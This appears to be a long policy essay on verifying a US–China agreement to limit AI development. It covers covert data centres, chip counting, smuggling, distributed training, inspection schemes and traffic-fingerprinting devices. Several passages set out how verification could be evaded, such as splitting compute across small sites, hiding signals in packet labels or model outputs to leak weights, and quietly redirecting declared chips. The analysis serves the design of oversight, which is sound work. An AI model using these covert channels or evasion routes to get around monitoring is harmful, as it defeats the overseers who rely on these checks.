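A data centre would be harder to detect at a plant that already uses a lot of electricity. An aluminium smelter can draw several hundred megawatts for ordinary reasons, so an inspector could learn little from its power lines and electricity bill, but more from its production. A smelter that still drew full power but no longer received much raw material or shipped much metal would be worth a visit. Checking this requires trade and transport records as well as photographs, and in a closed state the records may be false.

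### Many small sites

Inspectors would probably have the most difficulty if the chips were divided among smaller buildings. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 500,000 H100-equivalents could be split evenly among five sites of about 84 MW each, all below Epoch's usual threshold. Smaller data centres can occupy ordinary commercial buildings, where the Federation of American Scientists' analyst would not expect to see the distinctive equipment of a large campus.

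But splitting a project across five sites also gives inspectors five chances to find one. Suppose they have a 20% chance each year of finding a single large site, the rate in the earlier model of a hidden project. If the small sites are all equally likely to be found, and inspectors find each independently, splitting the project helps the cheat only if each site has less than about a 4.4% chance of being found per year. At 5% each, inspectors would have a 23% chance of finding at least one. They might then follow its staff, suppliers or network connections to the others. Training across scattered sites also has technical drawbacks, which limit how finely a project can usefully be divided.

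Small sites will become more of a problem as chips improve. Epoch finds that the record for compute at a single data centre has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. If both trends continue, the compute that a megawatt supports will double roughly every two years. The 500,000 H100-equivalents that need 420 MW today would fit in one building using under 100 MW in about four years. A hidden project would need the newest chips to benefit, and the people who installed them could still reveal it. But an agreement that relied on satellites to catch anything above a fixed number of megawatts would allow more hidden compute every year.

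## What a hidden project could achieve

Counting chips gets around this problem, because an inspector who knows how many exist can ask where each one is, however little electricity it uses. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* extrapolates from efficiency trends to estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts. At that rate, a hidden stock of 500,000 would draw less than 140 megawatts, about a third of what it would draw at Colossus 2's efficiency. A satellite analyst might miss a building that size, but an inspector counting chips would still find them unaccounted for.

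### Few makers, many records

AI chips can be counted because they come from so few companies. Nvidia, Huawei and others design them, and a few manufacturers, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China, produce them. Most chips go to giant data centres, and according to Astral Codex Ten, investigators could trace the rest through the makers' customer records. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large sites that owners could declare. Under *Plan A*, the United States and China would move nearly all their chips, old and new, to declared sites.

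MIRI also starts with chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it accepts that many of the ideal technical tools for verification don't exist yet, but argues that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often take their place. An inspector today could compare the serial numbers of chips in a data centre with a sales record, but no one can check an algorithm that way.

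The count itself is a subtraction:

missing chips = chips made − chips found − chips scrapped

In AI Futures Project's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and a covert project hides about 500,000 of them. To notice that many missing, inspectors would need a total accurate to within 0.25%. Scrapped chips could easily make the total less accurate than that. If 5% of the world's chips failed each year, owners would write off 10 million H100-equivalents, twenty times the hidden stock. A government could report working chips as broken, so inspectors would need to see the chips reported as broken. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts for plutonium, but measurement error always leaves them some doubt, while chips can be counted exactly.

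There may also be fewer chips to find than the figure suggests. If a chip sold in 2029 does the work of ten H100s, the hidden stock would be only 50,000 of them.

A secret factory would defeat any count of chips, because nobody would know how many it had made. A participant in AI Futures Project's online discussion quotes a news report that former engineers of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, completed a prototype of such a machine in China in 2025. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip, and the Chinese government was aiming for 2028. The machine is only one part of a factory, since making a chip takes thousands of steps. A factory is also large and uses a lot of power, so looking for buildings remains useful even when the main method is counting chips.

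### Training across scattered sites

Counting chips also works when a project divides them among many small buildings. How much this matters depends on whether chips in separate buildings can train a large model together.

In ordinary training, each chip works on its own share of the data, and all the chips exchange their adjustments to the model after every step. The exchange has to be very fast, so developers put the chips side by side. A method from Google DeepMind called DiLoCo lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their changes. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while training continues and rounds the numbers it sends. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) described tests of it in his newsletter, *Import AI 398*, on models with between 35 million and 4 billion parameters. The models scored about as well as conventionally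 trained ones, and training them took about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

Suppose a government wants to train a model with a trillion parameters at several sites. At two bytes per parameter, the sites exchange two terabytes at each step. If a step takes ten seconds, they need a connection of about 1,600 gigabits a second. Cutting that by a factor of 100 leaves 16 gigabits a second, which an ordinary fibre link can carry. But this assumes the method works as well on a model 250 times larger than any in those tests.

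The largest distributed training run that Clark mentions produced INTELLECT-1, a model from the company Prime Intellect with 10 billion parameters, trained on about a trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, by a standard approximation that multiplies parameters by tokens by six. DeepSeek-R1 took almost 70 times as many. INTELLECT-1 would still have needed approval under MIRI's draft treaty.

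These results, from early 2025, show that scattered training works at moderate size, but they don't settle whether it would work at the frontier. They do weaken Joe Webster's argument that a covert programme would want a single large campus. A government can choose a few well-connected sites, which is much easier than coordinating volunteers over the internet. An agreement that relied only on searching for big campuses would therefore carry a considerable risk of missing a covert programme, and counting chips would reduce that risk.

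### How many chips could go missing

AI Futures Project's supplement *Covert AI Projects* estimates with 80% confidence that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China diverts the compute competently and starts a year before a deal, when auditors would not yet be at the factories. It also assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. A reader quotes the estimate in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions.

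Other accounts of the same analysis give different figures. Converting them all to the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents makes them easier to compare.

| Figure | Share of world compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 80% range | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Hidden project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median that the reader reports | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| Top of the 80% range | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
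| Chips left over if 98.5% are tracked | 1.5% | 3 million |

According to a reply to the reader, the median of 1.5 million does not account for detection. The scenario's 500,000 would fit a project in which inspectors found two thirds of that, though the writers may just have chosen the number for their story. The 1.5% left untracked is almost the same as the top of the range. It makes much more sense as a cautious limit on what could be missing than as a forecast that China would hide 3 million.

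Astral Codex Ten also applies the 98.5% to China's chips alone, which makes a second reading possible. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million), or 14% of the world total of 20 million. If China's share were the same in 2029, 1.5% of its chips would be about 420,000 H100-equivalents, close to the scenario's 500,000. The top of the supplement's range would mean hiding a tenth of China's chips.

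The 200 million figure is itself a forecast. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from the same group, projected that the world's stock of chips would grow 2.25 times a year and reach 100 million in December 2027. Another year at that rate would take it past 200 million. The forecast implied about 18 million chips at the end of 2025, slightly more than the roughly 15 million that chip makers had delivered by then. If growth slows, hiding the same percentage of the stock will yield fewer chips.

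### What smuggling shows about tracking

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have been trying to get them there undetected. Gregory Allen, a policy researcher, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2025 that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. He cited journalists who had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. At about $31,000 a chip, the eight networks would have moved at least 26,000 H100s in total.

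Smugglers have probably brought far more AI compute into China than public evidence shows. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, which is a little under half of the median estimate and less than a fifth of the highest.

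Epoch's median would be about a third of China's total compute, but only 24% of ChinaTalk's larger total. The totals probably differ mostly because ChinaTalk includes compute that Chinese users rent abroad through the cloud.

Trade records alone reveal much less. The non-profit investigative group C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 430 H100s. C4ADS also found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, has a network of owners who may have ties to China. Such ties are a reason to check where the hardware is, but they don't prove that anyone diverted it.

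Epoch's estimate of the missing compute ranges from 1.9% to 10.7% of the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide by late 2025, with a median of 4.4%. Even the low end is above the top of AI Futures Project's range, which is 1.4%. Inspectors would have to find about 94% of the missing compute to reduce a 4.4% loss to the scenario's 0.25%.

Smuggling chips into China breaks American law, but nobody has to hide them from the Chinese authorities once they arrive, so many presumably sit in ordinary data centres. Under a deal, foreign inspectors might be able to visit those buildings and add the chips to the list. But the smugglers were mostly traders trying to make money, whereas a government with a year to prepare could falsify records, control who visits a site and use chips already in the country. The smuggling figures therefore don't refute AI Futures Project's estimate, but they show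 how much tracking would have to improve for it to be right.

### From missing chips to years

AI Futures Project thinks a hidden project would need more than a decade to become dangerous. A reader of the scenario was baffled that one year of work would take more than ten. As the reader understood it, the deal stops the leaders about a year short of superintelligence, yet the hidden project gets there only around 2044.

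The project holds that compute drives progress. The hidden developer it considers has 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has 200 million, about half of which are used for AI research and development. According to a comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, such a developer would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

A simple model shows how a hidden project's time is spent. It is much cruder than AI Futures Project's model, and its inputs are illustrative assumptions chosen to produce a similar result, so the agreement doesn't confirm either model.

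Effective compute is chips multiplied by efficiency, so a project with one-thirtieth of the leaders' chips needs methods 30 times as efficient to train what the leaders could train when the deal began. If a dangerous system needs ten times more effective compute than that, the project has to make its methods 300 times as efficient. This is 5.2 years of normal progress if efficiency normally triples every year.

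The hidden project can't work at normal speed, since it has fewer chips for testing ideas. Suppose that a laboratory with a quarter of the chips does research half as fast. Then one with a thirtieth works at 0.18 of normal speed. Methods that others publish, or that spies bring home, might add another 0.2. In general,

years = log₃(k × J) / (1/√k + L)

where k is how many times fewer chips the project has than a leader had, J is the remaining jump in effective compute, and L is the speed that it gains from outside methods. With k = 30, J = 10 and L = 0.2, the answer is 5.2 / 0.38, or 13.6 years.

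The leaders' remaining year of work accounts for only 2.1 of the 5.2 years of progress. The other 3.1 years arise because the project has too few chips to repeat what the leaders had already done. The project then makes all 5.2 years of progress at 38% of normal speed.

Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Input | Starting value | Years if the input is a third as large | Years if it is three times as large |
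|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden chips | 500,000 | 20.3 | 8.1 |
| Remaining jump in effective compute | 10 times | 11.0 | 16.2 |
| Speed gained from outside methods | 0.2 | 20.8 | 6.6 |

Methods developed outside a hidden project matter most to it, though only slightly more than chips. The difference is larger in practice because inspectors can put an upper limit on the number of missing chips, but nobody can do that for the next discovery. One published method that made training 100 times as efficient would cut the project's remaining time from 13.6 years to 2.6.

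The number of chips is still uncertain enough to change the conclusion. The model gives 8.1 years for the reader's median of 1.5 million chips and 5.7 years for the top of the supplement's range. Astral Codex Ten gives more than a decade for a hidden share of 1.5%, while the scenario's covert project has about a sixth of that share. In this model, only the smaller stock takes more than ten years.

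The starting point matters more if the project has a copy of the leaders' weights. It could then build on a finished system without training an equivalent one, and in the best case would have only the last factor of ten to cover, which would take 5.5 years. The project would still need chips to run the system, so 500,000 chips would support far fewer AI researchers than a leader could run.

The model leaves out factors that could speed up or slow down the project. A patient developer could let its final training run last a year, where a commercial laboratory would stop after three months. The run would then need only a quarter of the computing power, which would cut the total from 13.6 years to about 10. Chip failures would slow the project. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion believed that most chips fail after about five years of use, and didn't remember the supplement dealing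 with this. If the hidden stock shrank by 5% a year without replacements, the 13.6 years would become about 17. At 10% a year, they would become about 25. The project could replace failed chips, but it would have to get each new batch past the auditors.

It is also uncertain how strongly research speed depends on the number of chips. The project would need 22 years if speed were directly proportional to the number of chips, but 10 years if it were proportional to the cube root of that number.

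Inspectors would also have a decade to find a hidden project. AI Futures Project expects that by 2040 the two governments would be very confident that no covert project existed, thanks partly to reliable lie detectors, which don't exist yet, and to ways of checking AI work without exposing its contents. It also thinks inspectors would very probably find a hidden effort of this size even without new technology, though it is less sure of that.

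### Why a later deal leaves less time

In the scenario, the deal takes effect about a year before AI can take over writing software. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the prospects at that point as very good, and even better if the deal comes earlier. Covert projects become much more worrying if the deal comes during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly speed up the development of their successors.

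If the leaders cover the last factor of ten before anyone signs a deal, the hidden project only has to make up for its shortage of chips, and the time it needs falls from 13.6 years to 8.1. By that stage AI systems can also do much of the research. If they triple the speed of the project's own work, it needs just over four years. A later deal also gives spies more time to copy better systems.

A deal may become easier to reach as it becomes less useful. *Additional research for Plan A* expects governments to be more willing to take unprecedented steps once AI has had larger effects on the world. It recommends trying for a deal now but accepts that the political will may not come until later.

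A deal could also fail by being too strict. Kokotajlo's group, AI Futures Project, has considered a stricter plan in which governments dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. A supporter of this idea estimated that rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive a broken agreement. AI Futures Project replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage in *Plan A*, where everyone else also has advanced AI, but might give a large one in a world that had given up AI. The supporter answered that a hidden project would still need robots and factories to turn a clever system into power, and that other governments would notice it building them.

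### Better methods on fewer chips

Any limit on chips becomes less effective as training methods improve. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run that needed 500,000 chips would need about eight after ten years. At a fifth of that pace, it would need about 55,000. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once ordinary academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, no government could trust another to keep a deal, because anyone might be hiding a few supercomputers. *Plan A* therefore tries to hold back new methods while letting the number of chips grow, since AI Futures Project reasons that methods spread to covert projects and chips don't.

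One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion doubted that governments could do this. In the participant's scenario, a company publishes a vague paper about a minor improvement that turns out to make its AI noticeably more capable. Competitors copy it, an understaffed regulator takes months to work out what happened, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over an obscure measurement. On this view, regulation might at most halve the pace of algorithmic progress. If the remaining progress reached the hidden project, L would be 0.5 in the model and the project would need 7.6 years.

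The history of AI doesn't show how little compute a dangerous system could eventually use. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* argued that a human brain performs roughly as many operations a second as one H100. If so, the 1.5 million chips in the median estimate could run more than a million simulated minds, given software as efficient as a brain. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, and nobody knows how to write such software. But the comparison gives some reason to think that a few hundred thousand chips are safe only as long as their owner lacks a good enough method.

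The only obstacle to a secret project rediscovering methods that everyone else had banned would be the experiments needed to find them. In the model, a project working alone at 0.18 of normal speed would need about 5.5 years to repeat a year of the industry's algorithmic progress. It could go faster if it knew roughly what it was looking for, since its researchers could then avoid trying many things that don't work. If a method was banned after publication, as would often happen in a system that makes all research public, the project wouldn't have to rediscover it.

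If about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, most of what leaks would be useless to a project with 500,000 chips, and L could be well below 0.2. That would favour *Plan A*, but the 90% is only a guess, and the model's result depends more on L than on any other input.

### Declared chips that change their purpose

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a danger from chips that inspectors know about, not just those nobody has counted. Under *Plan A*, companies keep building data centres and publishing new methods, while governments forbid the most dangerous uses of both. Chips and banned methods accumulate over the years, and a government that left the deal could combine them at once, without the long research effort that a hidden project would need.

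The hidden chips are few compared with the number the world could have by 2035. If the world's stock doubled every year from 200 million at the start of 2029, it would reach 12.8 billion by then. One per cent of that is 128 million, more than 250 times what the scenario's covert project has. Forethought thinks that a defector could reach superintelligence within a week. This is a guess about how fast AI could improve itself, and no evidence from today's systems comes close to testing it, but the objection would still be serious if it took six months. Forethought also notes that more and more companies and countries would have enough chips and the methods to try throughout the 2030s.

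AI Futures Project foresaw the problem and relies on what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each side keeps its newest data centres where the other could destroy them, so a government that broke the deal would expect to lose the chips that made breaking it worthwhile. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* treats this threat as central to the plan. The threat could work well against a government that openly leaves the deal, but it would be harder to use against one that quietly gives a small share of its declared chips a new task. The other side would have to recognise the change and decide to bomb a data centre before the new system was finished. If the system took a week to finish, the other side would have hardly any time to check whether the alarm was real.

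*Additional research for Plan A* recognises that governments could instead limit chips and let methods improve, and that this would be easier to enforce. Governments would have fewer declared chips to redirect if the deal collapsed. But a covert project would benefit from every improvement in methods, and its 500,000 chips would be a larger share of the world's total. Which plan is safer depends on whether a government is more likely to hide chips for ten years or to misuse its declared ones in a few weeks. Misusing declared chips is quicker and needs no secret buildings, but inspectors would already be at the sites and would have a chance to stop it if they could tell what the chips were computing.

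## Checking declared work without exposing its secrets

To find out what the chips at a declared site are computing, an inspector has to see some of the work, which contains what companies and governments most want to keep secret. Arms control has long had the same problem, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that it is the main reason rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons. A state can prove that it isn't arming by letting a rival look anywhere, but the rival may then also learn how weak the state's defences are and where to strike.

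### How much inspection a rival can accept

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one that could arm in secret and one that watches it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating. It also mustn't reveal so much that the watching state would do better to attack, or to arm itself, than to keep the agreement. If m is the chance that monitoring detects secret arming in a given period, a deal that relies on inspections is possible only if

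lowest m that deters cheating ≤ highest m that is safe for the inspected state

Some illustrative numbers show what sets the lower limit. Suppose a deal saves the two states 10 units in all by sparing them an arms race, and the watching state offers the whole saving as a reward for compliance. Secret arming costs 1 unit and has a 10% chance of success in each period, and success is worth 60 units more to the cheat than getting caught. The expected gain from cheating is then 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. The cheat loses the reward if monitoring catches it, and also if it succeeds, since everyone can then see the new weapons. Leaving out the small discount for future payoffs, cheating doesn't pay if

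(0.1 + 0.9m) × 10 ≥ 5

so m has to be at least 44%. If the chance of success rises to 15%, m has to be at least 76%. Faster research would therefore call for closer inspection, because a cheat could finish before anyone noticed.

The upper limit on inspection depends on which other secrets inspectors could learn while checking declared work. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. For AI, protecting those other secrets is therefore as important as detecting violations.

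The talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles, first failed and then succeeded because of concerns about what inspectors might see. The missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites couldn't keep track of them. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Soviet leaders refused because they expected the inspectors to study their other weapons. American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

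In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for access to only one missile factory. They devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles made there. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought the inspections would be good enough. Soviet political leaders had meanwhile concluded that their military was mostly protecting itself from embarrassment.

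The Soviet Union also had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, from March 1985. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic changes, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible by creating uncertainty. In Vaynman's account, governments that had expected deception then take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. Those that had relied on informal understandings hedge by making agreements with light monitoring.

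### What an inspector would ask at a declared site

An AI treaty would need something like that missile sensor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how it might work for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Owners would declare their large clusters and what they use them for. Besides looking for undeclared sites, inspectors would then ask three questions.

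| Question | What goes in | What the inspector learns | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the declared work really happen? | Code, data, model weights and intermediate results | Whether a rerun gives about the same result | All of those inputs |
| Does it meet the rules? | The declared model, data and code, plus the inspector's tests | Pass or fail | The owner's inputs and, if the inspector wishes, the tests |
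| Is all the computing accounted for? | The declared work, plus sensor readings from the chips | Whether the totals match | The content of the work |

Inspectors could check that a company trained a model the way it says by repeating random stretches of the training. Suppose the company saved a copy of the model every hour. The inspectors pick an hour, start from the copy saved at its beginning, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether they get something close to the next copy. They do this on a small cluster of computers whose chips they supply and guard, so they can trust the result. The company controls the room around the cluster, including every cable and everyone who leaves, so it can make sure that only the result gets out.

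Reruns rarely match exactly, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors therefore have to accept a near match, which leaves some room for cheating. A company might also invent a plausible series of saved copies without doing the training. Researchers have proposed further tests to catch such forgeries, but Baker and colleagues list detecting them as an open problem.

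Once inspectors know that they have the right model, they can test whether it meets the rules. One way is to use confidential computing, a hardware feature that lets each side supply encrypted information only an agreed program can read. Inspectors can then test the model without seeing its weights or revealing their questions to the company, which might otherwise prepare for them. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

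This check can only be as good as the tests, and a model might pass them all and still be dangerous. A cap on training operations is easier to verify, but may not closely match the risk it is meant to limit.

The chips themselves may not be secure enough either. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technology. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s would cost $120 billion. They therefore also consider attaching separate devices to existing chips.

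A company could truthfully declare one training run and hide another at the same site. To rule this out, inspectors would calculate how much computing the declared jobs needed and compare it with how much the chips had done, as estimated from power meters and other sensors. Undeclared work would either make the declared jobs look unusually slow or make the chips use more power than those jobs required.

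Even small errors could hide a large training run. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 5% of the total computation is the work of 5,000 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, those chips would take about six days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the size at which MIRI's draft treaty bans a training run, and 23 days to match the training of DeepSeek-R1. Inspectors also have to estimate how fast an honest company would have run the declared jobs, which Baker and colleagues count as another unsolved problem.

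A cheat has to get past only one check, and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 40% of undeclared computing, the system as a whole catches roughly 40% of determined cheats. Each check therefore needs a backup. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- taps on the cables between chips
- sensors, such as power meters, combined with reruns of declared work
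- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services

Each layer, if fully developed, is supposed to answer all the questions on its own. If three layers each had a 60% chance of catching a given violation and failed independently, there would be a 94% chance that at least one caught it. In practice some failures would happen together. For example, a government able to corrupt the supply of chips might also be able to corrupt the supply of sensors.

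### Recording everything that goes in and out

A company won't trust a recorder on its data centre's cables if the inspectors built it, since it might send them the company's secrets. The inspectors won't trust one that the company built, and it is very hard to prove that a processor contains no hidden circuits. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a way round this in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Their device would sit on every cable between a cluster and the outside world and make it hard for a company to get the results of undeclared work out of the building.

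It would work like this:

1. All traffic passes through the device, where a processor that the inspectors trust turns each batch of messages into a hash. This is a short string of digits that serves as a fingerprint. Anyone who has the messages can calculate the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the messages.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, over a separate optical fibre. A splitter on this fibre, which contains no processor, diverts some of the light to the company. The company calculates the hashes for itself and checks that nothing else has gone out.
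3. The company stores the messages. It can't alter them later, because they would then give a different hash.
4. The inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the company sends the matching messages to a secure facility. If the hashes agree, these are the messages that went through the cable. The facility can then run the declared model again to see whether it produces the same outputs.

Inspectors don't have to check every record. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

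A company could still try to hide signals in parts of the traffic that the hashes leave out, such as the technical labels on each packet of data or the exact time it is sent. So the device overwrites free space in the labels with random digits and releases packets on a fixed schedule. If one side chose the digits, it could use them to send signals, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's. The device then writes 1 where the two numbers differ and 0 where they match. If the company commits to 0110 and the inspectors to 1010, the result is 1100. Neither side can control the result, and both can use further splitters to check that the device is using those digits.

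Nobody has built this device. The only test Cankaya and colleagues report is a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. They say the design still needs empirical validation and that specialists should try to break it. They also point out that other engineers have already made the main components, including equipment that cleans packet labels at 100 gigabits a second, and they expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

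Their other figures are estimates. A cluster of 100,000 chips answering customers' questions at full speed would produce at most about 1,260 petabytes of messages a year. The hard drives to store them would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

The most serious remaining leak is in the AI's answers. Since reruns don't match exactly, a company could hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token the model produces. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would leak 40 megabits a second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would close this leak. Cankaya and colleagues note that DeepSeek published software in April 2026 that is supposed to do this with little loss of speed.

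They leave several problems to others. Their device doesn't show whether the declared work is allowed, find undeclared sites, or limit what a company can secretly send into a data centre. It relies on guards and other physical checks to rule out other connections, including radio signals and signals through the power lines. It also doesn't stop a company from doing undeclared work inside the building if the results can stay there or are small enough to slip out. For example, a company could use a secret model to do research in the same data centre without moving the weights.

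### How far the equipment has come

In August 2026, Perrigo (2026) reported in TIME magazine, in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, that a small group of engineers was still developing verification equipment that could make slowing down possible. At the start of December, David (in Somerville) (2026) judged in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools weren't ready to deploy. He describes himself as a non-expert, but Baker and colleagues had likewise found that many of the technologies didn't exist yet or hadn't been thoroughly tested.

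David (in Somerville) concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better verification tools, the data centres could be switched on again for permitted work. This would make a treaty much cheaper for both sides, since most of their chips could go on serving customers. Fist and colleagues want the US government to speed up the development of such tools so that countries that don't trust each other can make agreements.

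### Inspectors inside the companies

AI Frontiers argues that governments needn't wait for the equipment. Under its proposal, Whole-Lab Inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work beside staff at frontier companies in both countries, with broad physical access. They could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip activity.

Companies already collect most of this information. According to AI Frontiers, most of them record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. A company would only have to let inspectors read its records, and AI systems could search them for anything a person should look at. Inspectors could then enforce quite detailed rules, such as limits on how long AI agents may work without supervision or on which abilities a company may add to a model after its initial training. According to AI Frontiers, this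 alone could support several years of delay, during which the two countries could develop better equipment.

One objection is that foreign inspectors would learn the company's algorithmic secrets. AI Frontiers replies that a determined state can steal these anyway. Researchers move between companies and post their discoveries on internal message boards, and spies can bribe employees or break into the network. It also points to the American and Russian inspectors who visited each other's bases for more than two decades and counted nuclear warheads by hand.

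Warheads are a poor comparison because an inspector doesn't learn how to make one by counting them, but an inspector who reads a company's code and experiment logs learns a good deal about how to train its models. The argument about theft is better, but it depends on a leak revealing as much as full access would. A spy gets whatever he can reach and may not know whether it works, while an inspector could see which methods had worked and which had failed, then ask the people who tried them.

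The inspectors' own country might use what they learned to advance a covert project. In the earlier model, tripling what outside methods contribute roughly halves the time a hidden project needs. Whole-Lab Inspection could therefore help the projects that most threaten an agreement, unless inspectors could also find them. If the agreement collapsed, the leading country would also resume the race with a smaller lead.

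In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Whole-Lab Inspection easily meets the requirement for detection at the companies it covers, but may reveal more than the inspected state can safely allow. The size of that risk depends on what the secrets are worth. Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, nearly everyone would have the algorithms anyway, so inspectors would learn little new. A government inspecting its own companies would also cause less alarm. The risk is a strong objection to inspections between the United States and China, because American companies are ahead and their methods are secret.

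Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could see everything and report only whether a state was complying. An AI system could perhaps do the same with a company's logs. But each side would need to be sure that the monitor was honest and that the other side didn't control it, which raises much of the same problem as trusting a processor.

The United Nations inspections of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War show what can happen if that trust is missing. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting against Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at the presidential palaces and at the office that both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. Senior American officials took this as evidence that he had weapons to hide. A government that keeps inspectors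 out of a secret AI laboratory is therefore not necessarily cheating. It may have a military project there that the agreement allows, or it may not want foreigners to see how it protects the site.

### Why limits on research are harder to check

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. The same governments never agreed on limits for air forces, partly because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Coe and Vaynman report that inspections could have addressed this problem, but Britain feared they would reveal how low its military stocks were.

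A large training run resembles a battleship in this respect, and research on algorithms resembles the aircraft industry. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to limit costly military competition without losing valuable civilian uses of the same technology. An experiment that makes training more efficient could help produce a better medical model or a more dangerous general one, and the code might look the same in both cases.

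Many experiments are also too small for sensors to detect. An experiment on 100 chips uses 0.1% of a 100,000-chip cluster, far less than the 5% error in the earlier example. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale computing out of their scheme because checking it would intrude on many more people and require more precise methods.

Research results are smaller still. A page of text describing a new method contains about 24,000 bits. It could leave a data centre in less than a thousandth of a second through the leak that Cankaya and colleagues found in AI answers. If engineers closed that leak and the only one left was the pattern of apparent hardware failures, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate could carry about 1,000 bits a day, the page would take a little over three weeks to get out and a one-terabyte model would take more than 20 million years. So traffic recording could eventually become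 very good at keeping secret weights inside a building, but it will never be much use for protecting secret ideas, which researchers can also carry out in their heads.

Governments could address part of the problem by limiting compute. Baker and colleagues suggest that, if more time were needed to prepare defences, rules might cover algorithmic experiments that use a lot of compute. Inspectors under AI Frontiers' proposal would start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they were capabilities research. If algorithmic progress depends mainly on scale, this would catch most of the important work. It would catch much less if a lot of progress came from experiments that use little compute, and a strict limit would also stop some large experiments that were harmless or made AI safer.

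To check cheap experiments, inspectors need to know why researchers are running them. Sensors can't measure that, so inspectors have to read what the researchers write and ask them about it. Enforcing limits on research therefore requires the kind of inspection that reveals the most secrets.

### What staff can tell inspectors

Interviews and whistleblowers can help answer all three questions about a declared site, and they can also help with undeclared sites. They need no new equipment, so Baker and colleagues think governments could introduce them before the other parts of the scheme. They also fail for different reasons than machines do, since a government that has learned to falsify power meter readings still has to keep its engineers quiet.

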